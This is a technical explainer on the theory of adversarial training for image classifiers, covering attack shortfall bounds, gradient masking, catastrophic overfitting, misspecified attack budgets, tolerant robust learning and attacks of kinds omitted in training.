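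A similar bound holds if the attack always finds at least a fraction α of the maximum loss, so that Ŵ(θ) ≥ αW(θ) for every model. Dividing by α gives W(θ̂) ≤ Ŵ(θ̂)/α. The chosen model has the lowest attacked loss, which is at most W(θ*), so W(θ̂) ≤ W(θ*)/α. With α = 0.8, the chosen model's worst-case loss is at most 0.05 when the best achievable is 0.04, and at most 0.50 when the best achievable is 0.40. If some model has a worst-case loss of zero, any positive α guarantees that the chosen model does too. This still requires the attack to find a positive loss for every model whose worst-case loss is positive.

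### Why the condition fails

Both bounds require the attack to work on every model the defender might choose. Suppose the defender has two candidates.

| | True worst-case loss | Loss the attack finds | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The defender picks B, expecting a worst-case loss of about 0.10, but the actual worst-case loss is 0.95. Both bounds still hold, but the one with δ = 0.85 allows a loss of up to 1.25, and the one with α = 0.10/0.95 allows up to 3.8. An error rate can't exceed 1, so neither bound rules out any possible value. A defender who had tested the attack only on A would have measured a shortfall of 0.02 and thought the attack nearly perfect.

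The defender goes wrong when the difference in shortfall exceeds the difference in true loss, and in the table these are 0.83 and 0.55.

Training makes this kind of mistake likely. The attacked loss equals the true worst-case loss minus the shortfall, so changing the parameters can lower the attacked loss by making the model more robust or by making the attack worse. The training loss doesn't show which happened, and with millions of parameters to adjust, there are many ways to make the attack worse.

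The usual way is gradient masking, in which damaging alterations exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. For example, a network may be so confident in the correct label that the loss around the original image is almost flat, and a short search then has no slope to follow. Or the surface may bend so sharply that the gradient at x points the wrong way a few steps further on. (The loss that guides the attack can also mislead it for reasons of its own, which a later section takes up.)

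### Checking whether the search has converged

A defender can at least check whether a search has stopped too early. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It is the largest further gain that the gradient at x′ predicts for any move within the attack set. When each pixel may move by at most ε, it equals

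c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

where g is the gradient of the loss at x′ and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose an image has two pixels that may each move 8 steps, and the loss rises by 0.03 per step in the first pixel and falls by 0.01 per step in the second. If the search has moved the first pixel by +8 and left the second alone, c = 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08. Moving the second pixel by −8 would gain that 0.08.

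The true maximum is guaranteed to be at most c above the loss found if the loss, as a function of the altered image, curves downward throughout the attack set. If the curvature is at least κ everywhere in the set, the image that maximizes the loss is also within a distance of √(c/κ) of x′. If, in addition, the training gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, the gradient computed at x′ is off by at most L√(c/κ). Gradient descent with small enough steps then lowers W until the slope of W is about that size.

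Networks do not satisfy this curvature condition in general, and without it a low c proves little. On a flat region g is zero, so c is zero too, even if the loss is large just outside that region. Model B in the table could have a c of zero on every image. A high c is more informative. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), which studies a popular variant of adversarial training, proves for one-dimensional inputs that if c stays above zero after enough steps to cross the budget, the steps did not all go in the same direction. The paper attributes this to a rugged loss surface.

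### Danskin's theorem and the training step

Once the attack finds x′, the training step lowers the loss on x′ as if it were an ordinary training image. But the worst alteration changes when the parameters change, so it is not obvious that the step lowers the worst-case loss.

The usual justification is a theorem John Danskin published in 1967. Suppose that the loss and its gradient in θ are continuous and that the attack set is closed and bounded. Then, as θ moves in a given direction, the maximum loss changes at a rate equal to the largest rate of change of the loss among the alterations that attain the maximum. If only one alteration attains it, the loss gradient at that alteration is the gradient of the maximum loss.

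Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that at any alteration that maximises the loss, the negative gradient is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, unless the gradient is zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false when several alterations tie for the highest loss.

A small example shows why. Suppose θ has two components, both currently zero, and two alterations of an image have losses 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂. Both losses equal 1, so the alterations tie for the worst case. The gradient for the first alteration is (2, 1), and a step of size s against it moves the parameters to (−2s, −s). The loss on the first alteration falls to 1 − 5s, but the loss on the second rises to 1 + 3s, so the worst-case loss rises however small s is. Latorre and colleagues likewise stress that the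 failure in their counterexample occurs at any learning rate.

Their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, uses several adversarial examples for each training step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that it searches for the weighted combination of the examples' gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the earlier example, equal weights give (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

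The false corollary may not do much harm. After the first step in the example, the attack finds the second alteration, and another step of size s takes the parameters to (0, −2s). The worst-case loss there is 1 − 2s, which is lower than at the start, even though the first step alone did not lower it. Gradient methods generally behave this way on convex functions with kinks. Network losses are not convex, but Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still does better than their method on networks with two common components, ReLU activations and batch normalisation. They say current theory can't explain this.

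Danskin's theorem concerns true maximisers, which an inexact attack may not find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, although the training works well in practice against the kind of alteration it uses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version for losses with kinks, which also needs at least one exact maximiser, and warns that a suboptimal alteration can produce a zero gradient. For example, a hinge loss is zero for any input classified correctly by a wide enough margin, and a failed search may end at such an input. The model then learns nothing from an image that a better attack would have made it misclassify.

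Mądry and colleagues made a more modest argument about inexact attacks. If the x′ that the attack finds is the worst alteration in some smaller region, the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. Training then makes progress against the alterations the attack finds, but may make none against the rest.

Adversarial training can be slow even when the attack is exact. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the worst alteration. If some linear classifier withstands every allowed alteration of the training data, gradient descent with a constant step size eventually drives the worst-case loss to zero, at a rate of roughly 1/t after t steps, but the constant in that rate depends on the data. For any attack budget and any number of steps, they construct a dataset on which the loss is still well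 above its minimum after that many steps and goes up infinitely often. Training without an attacker does not have this problem in the same setting.

### Guarantees that assume an oracle

Theorists often avoid the search problem by assuming an oracle, a procedure that solves part of the game to a stated accuracy. It matters whether that part is the attacker's or the defender's. In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) assume an oracle for the defender's part. The attacker chooses from a finite list of m loss functions with values between 0 and 1, such as one for each of m ways of corrupting images. For any weighting of these functions, the oracle returns a model whose weighted loss is at most β times the lowest possible, where β is at least 1.

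In each round the attacker puts exponentially more weight on the functions that have caused the highest total loss so far, and the defender's oracle returns a model for the new weights. After T rounds the defender draws at random from the T models. The worst-case expected loss of this mixture is at most

βv + √(2 ln m / T)

where v is the lowest worst-case loss of any single model. The proof takes three steps.

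1. In each round, the lowest possible weighted loss is at most v, because the minimax model has a loss of at most v on every function.
2. The oracle's model therefore has a weighted loss of at most βv.
3. The attacker's rule ensures that no single function, used in every round, would have given it an average loss more than √(2 ln m / T) above what it got.

With ten functions, the square-root term falls to 0.05 after 1,843 rounds, and each round requires training a network. The defender's inaccuracy multiplies the loss, while the attacker's regret adds to it. If the attacker used a worse rule, that rule's regret would replace the square-root term.

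This does not solve the problem of a weak pixel attack. The attacker's rule needs no search because it evaluates all m functions in every round, but no one can list every alteration of an image. A second limitation is that the guarantee is for a mixture of models rather than a single model. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single robust model is NP-hard in general, even with an exact oracle, so there is probably no efficient method. However, if the loss is convex in the model's predictions, as cross-entropy is, averaging the predictions of the T networks gives one deterministic ensemble with the same bound.

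*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) instead assumes an oracle for the attack, which finds the exact maximum of the loss every time. It proves that adversarial training can then get arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case loss of any classifier, on new data as well as on the training set, for general data distributions and attack sets. The proof also requires a network with a single hidden layer, parameters that stay near their starting values, and early stopping. None of these conditions is guaranteed to hold for deep networks trained with PGD, and the theorem does not establish how the result degrades as the attack gets worse.

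### Alternating best replies

Even with an exact attack, training can fail if the attacker and the classifier each play their best reply to the other's last move. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and takes the sign of the sum. The classifier is trained on a hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights.

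The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature averages y times some constant. A feature is non-robust if that constant is at most ε in absolute value, since the attacker can then cancel or reverse the feature's average relation to the label. The worst attack moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight.

In one of their experiments, a single robust feature equals the label y with probability 0.7 and −y otherwise. About 2,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.01y and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the attack budget is 0.02. A weak feature then goes through this cycle.

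1. On unaltered data its average is 0.01y, so the classifier gives it a positive weight.
2. The attacker subtracts 0.02y, and the average becomes −0.01y.
3. The classifier trains on the altered data and changes the weight to a negative one.
4. The attacker now adds 0.02y to the original feature, the average becomes 0.03y, and the classifier goes back to a positive weight.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on weights is large enough, the classifier always relies substantially on these features, so its weights never converge.

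The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, which they construct. The attacker moves each robust feature by ε towards the wrong label, and each weak feature just far enough to make its average zero. The weak features then carry no average signal, so the classifier's best reply gives them zero weight. The attacker can't improve on this either, because changing a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the output. They show that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. This does not conflict with the result of Pinot and colleagues that deterministic players have no equilibrium, because that result requires a penalty on the attacker for altering inputs.

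In the experiment, alternating training gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Balcan and colleagues also substituted the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimised the result directly, which is possible only because the model is linear. This gave 70% on both, the most that the robust feature allows. Accuracy on unaltered data was 30 points lower because this method ignores features that were accurate but easy to reverse.

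The attack was exact in every round, so the shortfall was zero and the alternation alone caused the failure. The earlier bound still holds because it applies to a defender who minimises Ŵ, not to one who minimises the loss on the previous round's alterations.

How far this applies to ordinary training depends on how fully the defender optimises against each attack. Balcan and colleagues tested a linear classifier on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. When the defender took one gradient step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as direct minimisation. Taking two steps lowered accuracy under attack by about 10 points, and taking three lowered it by almost 20. Practical adversarial training usually recomputes the attack before every step, so it is close to descent on W and far from the full best replies in the theorem.

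### Catastrophic overfitting

Ten-step PGD needs ten gradient computations before each training step, so defenders have long tried to train with single-step FGSM instead. This often works for a while and then fails abruptly. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster attacks for training, describes accuracy under multi-step attacks dropping to about 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

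Pan (2026) recorded the event on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In one run of plain FGSM training, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the parameters every 100 batches. The table compares two successive saves.

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
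| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Alignment of the training attack with PGD (1 = same direction) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

These two sets of parameters resemble models A and B. The true worst-case error was at least 56% before the collapse and at least 89% after it, but the training loss did not reflect this. Pan also saved a running average of the parameters, which stayed robust throughout, and measured the loss along the straight line from this average to the collapsed parameters. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters.

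The result was gradient masking. The model had 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack, but ten-step PGD broke it. A defender who checked for collapse with the three-step attack would have concluded that robustness was improving.

Unlike B in the two-model example, which had the lower attacked loss, the collapsed parameters did not have a lower training loss than the average. Pan concludes that the parameters drifted there and that nothing in the training loss pulled them back. But Pan's formal argument assumes that the drift has no persistent direction, and Pan says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements, so something does seem to push the parameters towards collapse.

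Other recent work looks for that push in the altered images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the single-step attack lowers the loss on some images, making them easier to classify. A few such images appear before the collapse, which suggests that the model is already slightly distorted. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule by which a network responds to a particular pattern, or trigger, in its input. On this account, the network overfits to the attack's pattern as if it were a trigger. That would explain why the attack can make an image easier to classify, which a merely ineffective attack would not do.

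### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The early remedy was to start FGSM from random points during training. *SORA* credits Wong and colleagues with showing in 2020 that this can avoid the collapse, but it has not proved dependable. Pan's comparison includes published benchmark results under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks used for evaluation. Training with random starts averaged 43.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with 0.1 for multi-step PGD training. Plain FGSM training still scored 37.3%, because the benchmark keeps the parameters from the epoch with the best validation result, which can come before a collapse.

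Later methods change the attack or penalise its failures. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* adds a penalty for images whose loss falls under attack, and claims to eliminate the collapse. A version of this penalty scored a steady 47.4% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so some runs probably collapsed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the shape of the single step to the gradient, which adds only 2% overhead to FGSM training. With a random start and an extra consistency term, the method reached 49.6% on CIFAR-10 over three runs.

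Pan keeps the attack unchanged and resets the parameters. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the method replaces the current parameters with their running average. Pan chose 8 because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 gave a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset only one epoch later, gave 7.9%.

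Pan applied this to a training method that collapsed in two of four runs without the reset. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.5%. Multi-step training with averaged parameters scored the same and took about twice as long. So a single-step attack need not reduce robustness much, provided its shortfall stays small until the end of training.

Pan calculates that four runs without collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%, so they are little evidence that training will reliably avoid it. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. The check also relies on an attack that can miss a collapse. In one collapsed run, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images although the model had lost its robustness on the test set.

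## What if the attack budget is set too small?

A defender may train against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and then face an attacker who uses 12/255. If the loss is smooth, the worst-case loss rises by at most a fixed rate times the difference between the two budgets. The error rate has no such limit, and a budget one step too small can turn a promised error rate of zero into an actual one of 50%.

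### The continuity bound

Let S(x) be the attack set the defender assumed and S⁺(x) the true, larger one, and let W(θ) and W⁺(θ) be the corresponding worst-case losses. Suppose every point of S⁺(x) lies within a distance h of some point of S(x), and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. With a pixel budget, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel, so if the defender assumed a budget of 8/255 and the true budget is 12/255, then h = 4/255.

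Let x⁺ be the most damaging point in S⁺(x), and x′ the point of S(x) closest to it. The loss at x⁺ is at most Kh higher than the loss at x′, which is at most the maximum over S(x). Averaging over images gives

W⁺(θ) ≤ W(θ) + Kh

Confining an attack to too small a set is like stopping its search early, so the bound for an attack shortfall applies with Kh in place of δ. The model with the lowest W is therefore at most Kh worse than the minimax model for the true set. If the defender sets the budget too large, the guarantee still holds, but the model may lose accuracy by defending against attacks that don't occur.

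A defender can compute a valid K for a trained network by multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change, but this product grows quickly with depth. If ten layers can each double a change and the loss adds no further amplification, K = 1,024. With h = 4/255, the loss could then rise by about 16 without exceeding the bound, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

### A linear classifier at four budgets

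K is easy to find for a linear classifier. The margin is the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the absolute values of the weights sum to 50 and an image has a margin of 2.0. The worst attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces it by 50ε in total.

| Budget | Worst-case margin | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss | Error |
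|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10/255 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 12/255 | −0.35 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1 |

Neither cross-entropy nor the hinge loss changes by more than 1 per unit of margin, so K = 50 for both. If the attack budget increases from 8/255 to 12/255, the bound implies that the loss can rise by at most 50 × 4/255 = 0.78. The hinge loss rises by exactly that much, so the bound can't be tightened in general. Cross-entropy rises by 0.38, about half as much.

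The error count stays at 0 until the budget reaches 10.2/255 and then jumps to 1. The continuity bound does not apply to this jump because no finite K is large enough to bound it.

### How many images lie just beyond the budget

An image's distance to an error is the size of the smallest alteration that makes the model misclassify it, or zero if the model already does. The worst-case error rate at budget ε is the share of images with a distance of at most ε. If the true budget is larger than the assumed one, the error rate rises by the share of images whose distance lies between the two. For example, if 43% of images have a distance of at most 8/255 and another 6% have a distance between 8/255 and 10/255, the error rate is 43% at the assumed budget of 8/255 and 49% at a true budget of 10/255.

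*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) uses the same decomposition for two classes. The worst-case error is the ordinary error plus the share of correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary. This second term equals ε times a quantity that acts as a length of the boundary. As ε shrinks to zero, that quantity converges, in a sense suited to minimisation problems, to the ordinary length of the boundary weighted by the density of the data along it. The average error over many images can therefore rise smoothly with ε, even though each image's error jumps, and the rate depends on how much data lies near the boundary.

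A low worst-case error rate at the training budget does not guarantee a low rate at a slightly larger budget. Suppose each input is a single brightness value from 0 to 255. Half of the data are at 0 with label −1, half are at 20 with label +1, and the classifier outputs +1 at or above a threshold. If the attacker can change the brightness by at most 8, every threshold above 8 and up to 12 has a worst-case error rate of zero, so a defender who minimises that rate may choose 8.5. If the true budget is 9, the attacker can move every point at 0 past 8.5, and the error rate is 50%. A threshold of 10 would still have made no errors.

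Cross-entropy is lowest at the threshold of 10 here, since it decreases as the margin widens. But the difference between thresholds shrinks as the classifier's score gets steeper, because the loss then approaches zero at every threshold that withstands the assumed attack.

A defender can look for such a cliff by attacking the finished model at several budgets. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 for an MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy dropped sharply shortly beyond 0.3. Many published comparisons give only one point on the curve. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, reports accuracy at 8/255 for pixel budgets. Two models with 57% there could have 55% and 20% at 10/255, and their scores would be the same. A curve from attacks also shows accuracy at its most flattering, because a search can miss the smallest damaging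 alteration. (Certified radii, which are proven lower limits on an image's distance to an error, bound the curve from the other side.)

### A formula for the slope

K is the steepest slope the loss might have anywhere, and the typical slope may be much lower. Distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst data distribution near an estimated one, has a formula for the typical slope.

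In this setting, the attacker changes the data distribution P into another distribution Q by moving inputs. The Wasserstein distance of order p between P and Q is the p-th root of the average of (distance moved)^p, using the way of turning P into Q that makes this average smallest. For a fixed model, V(r) is the highest expected loss over all Q within Wasserstein distance r of P. With p = ∞, the limit r applies to each input separately, and V(r) is the usual worst-case loss with ε = r. With p = 2, the limit applies to the root mean square of the distances moved, so the attacker can move some inputs further than r if it moves others less.

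Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, derived the slope of V at r = 0 for finite p above 1. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, applied it to image classifiers and included p = ∞:

V(r) = V(0) + rΥ + o(r), where Υ = (E ‖∇ₓℓ‖^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1

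Here ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and o(r) is a remainder that shrinks faster than r. For pixel budgets, ‖∇ₓℓ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Υ is the average of ‖∇ₓℓ‖ when p = ∞ and its root mean square when p = 2.

Suppose two equally common images have gradient sizes 1 and 3. If each can move by up to r, the expected loss rises by about 2r. If only the root mean square of the distances moved is limited to r, the attacker does best to move each image in proportion to its gradient size, by 0.45r and 1.34r, and the expected loss rises by about 2.24r. When p = ∞ and the budget limits the change to each pixel, the best attack under the formula is FGSM.

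Υ is at most K, and computing it takes one gradient per image, but the formula is exact only in the limit of small budgets.

### What the slope leaves out

For the linear classifier, the cross-entropy at ε = 0 has a slope of 5.96 per unit of budget. Extrapolating linearly from there predicts a loss of 0.31 at 8/255 and 0.41 at 12/255, but the true values are 0.50 and 0.89. The predictions are too low because the loss curves upwards as the margin shrinks. Adding the second-order Taylor term raises them to 0.44 and 0.70, which is still too low.

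For general distributions, Bartl and colleagues give an upper bound that includes a second-order term, valid for p above 2. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) replaces that term with an exact one, computed by averaging the curvature of the loss along the attack given by the first-order formula. However, the result requires that no single input have positive probability, which rules out a finite training set. The sufficient condition given for ordinary expected losses is that the loss curves downwards in the input, which the cross-entropy of a linear classifier fails to meet because it curves upwards.

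A defender who has already trained for 8/255 needs the slope at that radius, not at zero. Bartl and colleagues show that the same formula holds at a positive radius if the gradients are averaged over the worst-case distribution instead of P. In the linear example, the slope at 8/255 is 19.7, more than three times the slope at zero, and a straight line from that point predicts 0.81 at 12/255, which is much closer to 0.89. For a real network, however, the attack search can only approximate the worst-case distribution.

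The formula can also fail completely when the budget limits the average distance moved (p = 1), because the gradient at the data doesn't show how much the loss rises further away. In a counterexample by Bartl and colleagues, the loss is x², inputs range from −1 to 1, and all the data are at 0. The gradient there is zero, so the formula predicts no rise in loss. But an attacker with average budget r can move a share r of the data to 1, where the loss is 1, which raises the expected loss to r.

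Whether the slope gives a safe estimate of the loss at larger budgets depends on the type of budget. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that when the attacker's problem is linear in how it moves the data, the worst-case loss is a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit does less damage than the last. A line drawn from the assumed budget with the slope at that point is then an upper bound on the loss at every larger budget. Per-pixel budgets lack this property. In the table above, cross-entropy rises by 0.17 from 8/255 to 10/255 and by 0.21 from 10/255 to 12/255.

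### The promise is further off than the choice

A wrong budget affects both the figure the defender promises and the model the defender picks. With a smooth loss, the second effect is much smaller. Bartl and colleagues observe that for small r, the best of the models that are optimal without an attacker does as well under attack as a model trained against the attacker, up to a remainder that shrinks faster than r. Their formula for positive radii implies that, if the optimal model is unique, the extra loss from picking it for a slightly wrong budget also shrinks faster than the error in the budget.

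In linear regression, the worst-case error has an exact formula, so we can calculate the effect of training with the wrong budget. Suppose a defender uses ax to predict y, where y is x plus independent noise, and x and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1. If the attacker can shift x by a root mean square of up to r, the worst-case squared error is (√(1 + (1 − a)²) + r|a|)². The table shows the results of training with different values of r when the attacker's actual budget is 0.30.

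| Trained for r | Promised loss | True worst-case loss | Excess over the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.392 | 1.586 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1.484 | 1.576 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 | 1.572 | 1.572 | 0 |

A defender who trains for a budget r of 0.20 underestimates the true worst-case loss by 0.194, but the chosen model is only 0.014 worse than the best available. Halving the error in r roughly halves the underestimate and cuts the model's excess loss to a quarter. A defender who is unsure of the budget can therefore recompute the worst-case loss at a larger budget and often keep the same model. This does not work for the threshold classifier, because the error count is not smooth and many thresholds tie for the optimum at a budget of 8.

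### A budget that is right only on average

Bai and colleagues also tested what happens when the budget is right on average but wrong for individual images. They attacked leading networks from RobustBench in two ways. AutoAttack, limited to 8/255 on every image, reduced average accuracy to 57.7%. Their own attack, which only had to keep the root mean square over images at 8/255, reduced it to 45.5%. It made larger changes to images far from the decision boundary and smaller changes to images close to it.

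This attack worked only with a loss that excludes images already misclassified. With an ordinary attack loss, the same search left accuracy at 79.0%, even though the attacker had more freedom than in the per-image case. The attack shortfall was therefore at least 33 points, and a defender who relied on that search would have thought the looser budget was harmless.

The slope formula also gives a quick estimate of how many images an attack can cause a model to misclassify. If each newly misclassified image raises the loss from the average for correct images to the average for misclassified ones, accuracy drops by at most the rise in expected loss divided by the gap between those averages. For example, if the averages are 0.3 and 2.0 and Υ is 5, an attack budget of 4/255 raises the expected loss by about 0.078, so accuracy drops by at most about 4.6 percentage points. Bai and colleagues computed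 such estimates in about half a second per 100 images for mid-sized networks, while AutoAttack took several minutes.

The estimate makes the strong assumption that the attack barely changes the distribution of inputs within the correctly classified group and within the misclassified group. Taken literally, this excludes an attacker who shifts every image by r without changing any label. The estimate also inherits the error of the straight-line approximation. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound on accuracy was higher than the measured accuracy for some of the networks. Bai and colleagues say that their results hold for small attacks and warn against using them for larger ones.

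### Learning with slack

Besides bounding the budget error, learning theorists have built it into the definition of success. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2023) argues that people rarely know precisely how small a "small" alteration is. Requiring the best possible error at one exact budget therefore holds the learner to a somewhat arbitrary target.

In tolerant learning the defender has a class of classifiers, a random sample of labelled examples, a budget ε and a tolerance γ > 0. The learner succeeds if, with high probability,

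W at budget ε of the learned classifier ≤ lowest W at budget (1 + γ)ε of any classifier in the class + ξ

where ξ is a small permitted excess and the loss counts errors. With ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.25, the learner faces attacks of 8/255 in the test, and the standard of comparison is the best classifier for 10/255. If the defender could compute W exactly, training at the larger budget would satisfy this at once, because shrinking the budget never raises the loss. The difficulty is that the defender sees only a sample.

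Without slack, that difficulty is severe. The best known general methods may need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, which measures a class's flexibility by the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way. Choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss on the sample can fail however large the sample is. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, even for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. For any sample size, they construct attack sets for which every method that outputs a classifier from the class can fail. For each such method, there is a data distribution on which its worst-case error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class makes no errors. Their attack sets are highly artificial,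 and linear classifiers do not have this problem when the attack sets are balls of one fixed radius.

Slack helps because it lets the learner replace infinitely many alterations with finitely many. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give a short argument:

1. Lay a grid over the input space, fine enough that every point is within γε of a grid point.
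2. Choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the sample, where the attacker may use only grid points within (1 + γ)ε of each input.
3. In use, give each input the label that this classifier assigns to the nearest grid point.

If the final classifier errs at some z within ε of x, then the chosen classifier errs at the grid point nearest to z. That grid point is at most ε + γε from x, so the attacker in step 2 could have used it. Every successful attack at budget ε therefore corresponds to one that the learner already counted. Because each input has at most k grid points around it, a known result limits the VC dimension of the learning problem to about log k times that of the class. The guarantee then follows from standard sampling theory.

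The 2025 paper's second method does not use a grid. It finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the sample at the larger budget, then labels each input by majority vote over a ball of radius γε around it. The table gives the sample sizes for both papers' methods, where v is the VC dimension and d is the number of input dimensions. It omits constants, some logarithmic factors and the dependence on the probability of failure.

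| Method | Examples needed | Must some classifier make no errors at the larger budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, random alterations and majority vote | v(1 + 1/γ)^O(d) / ξ | Yes |
| 2023, compression of the sample | v·d·log(1 + 1/γ) / ξ² | No |
| 2025, majority vote | v(log v + d·log(1 + 1/γ)) / ξ | Yes |
| 2025, grid | v·d(log(1 + 1/γ) + log d) / ξ² | No |

In the last three rows, the number of examples needed grows about in proportion to v and depends on the tolerance γ only through a logarithm. Cutting γ from 25% to 1% multiplies log(1 + 1/γ) by less than three. The 2025 methods need about as many examples as the compression method but are far simpler.

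The final step, the vote or the grid, cannot always be dropped. The 2025 paper proves that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no method that outputs a member of the class can succeed, even with slack and ordinary balls as attack sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this step by assuming that the classifiers are regular, meaning roughly that every point lies in some ball on which the classifier gives a single label. A variant of plain minimisation on the sample then works for attack sets of any shape.

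These results do not yet give a usable number for image networks. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and γ = 0.25, the factor d(log(1 + 1/γ) + log d) is about 30,000. Ignoring constants, even a class with v = 1 would need some 3 million examples for ξ = 0.1, but the training set has only 50,000. The paper's upper limit on the number of grid points around one image has more than 6,500 digits. The majority vote needs no grid, but it assumes that training exactly minimises the worst-case error on the sample, which no attack search provides.

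Slack can also weaken the guarantee, an effect that the sample sizes don't show. In the threshold example, with data at 0 and 20, some threshold makes no errors at a budget of 8. With γ = 0.2, the reference budget is 9.6, where a threshold of 10 still makes no errors, so the guaranteed error rate is still at most ξ. With γ = 0.5, the reference budget is 12, where every threshold fails on at least half of the data. A learner could then fail on half of the data at a budget of 8 and still meet the definition.

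## What if real attacks are of a kind that training left out?

A defender may train against small changes to pixel values and then face an attacker who bends the image or shifts its colours. The continuity bound relies on every real attack being close to one that training covered, which holds when only the budget is wrong. An attack of another kind may be far from every attack used in training. The worst-case loss can then be 0 over the training attacks and 1 over the real ones, so no useful bound can exist without an assumption that links the two.

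### Two features and one missing attack

Suppose every input is a road sign with a colour and a shape. Each feature is either +1 or −1, and on unaltered signs both equal the label. The defender believes that attackers can only repaint signs, so the attack set in training includes changes to the colour but not the shape.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered signs | Error under repainting | Error under reshaping |
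|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the colour only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the shape only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adversarial training chooses the shape classifier, whose worst-case loss on the training attack set is 0. No other classifier achieves this, because repainting can produce all four combinations of colour and shape, and the label always equals the shape. An attacker who reshapes signs still causes an error every time, even though the search, the loss and the data were all exact.

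Any rule that turns the training loss into an upper bound on the loss under real attacks must return at least 1 when the training loss is 0, or it is false in this example. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the rule is useless.

How much lower the defender's loss could have been depends on what the real attacker can do. If the attacker can only reshape signs, the colour classifier would have made no errors, so the excess loss is 1. If the attacker can either repaint or reshape each sign, no classifier can achieve a loss below 0.5, because a sign with colour +1 and shape −1 may be a repainted −1 sign or a reshaped +1 sign.

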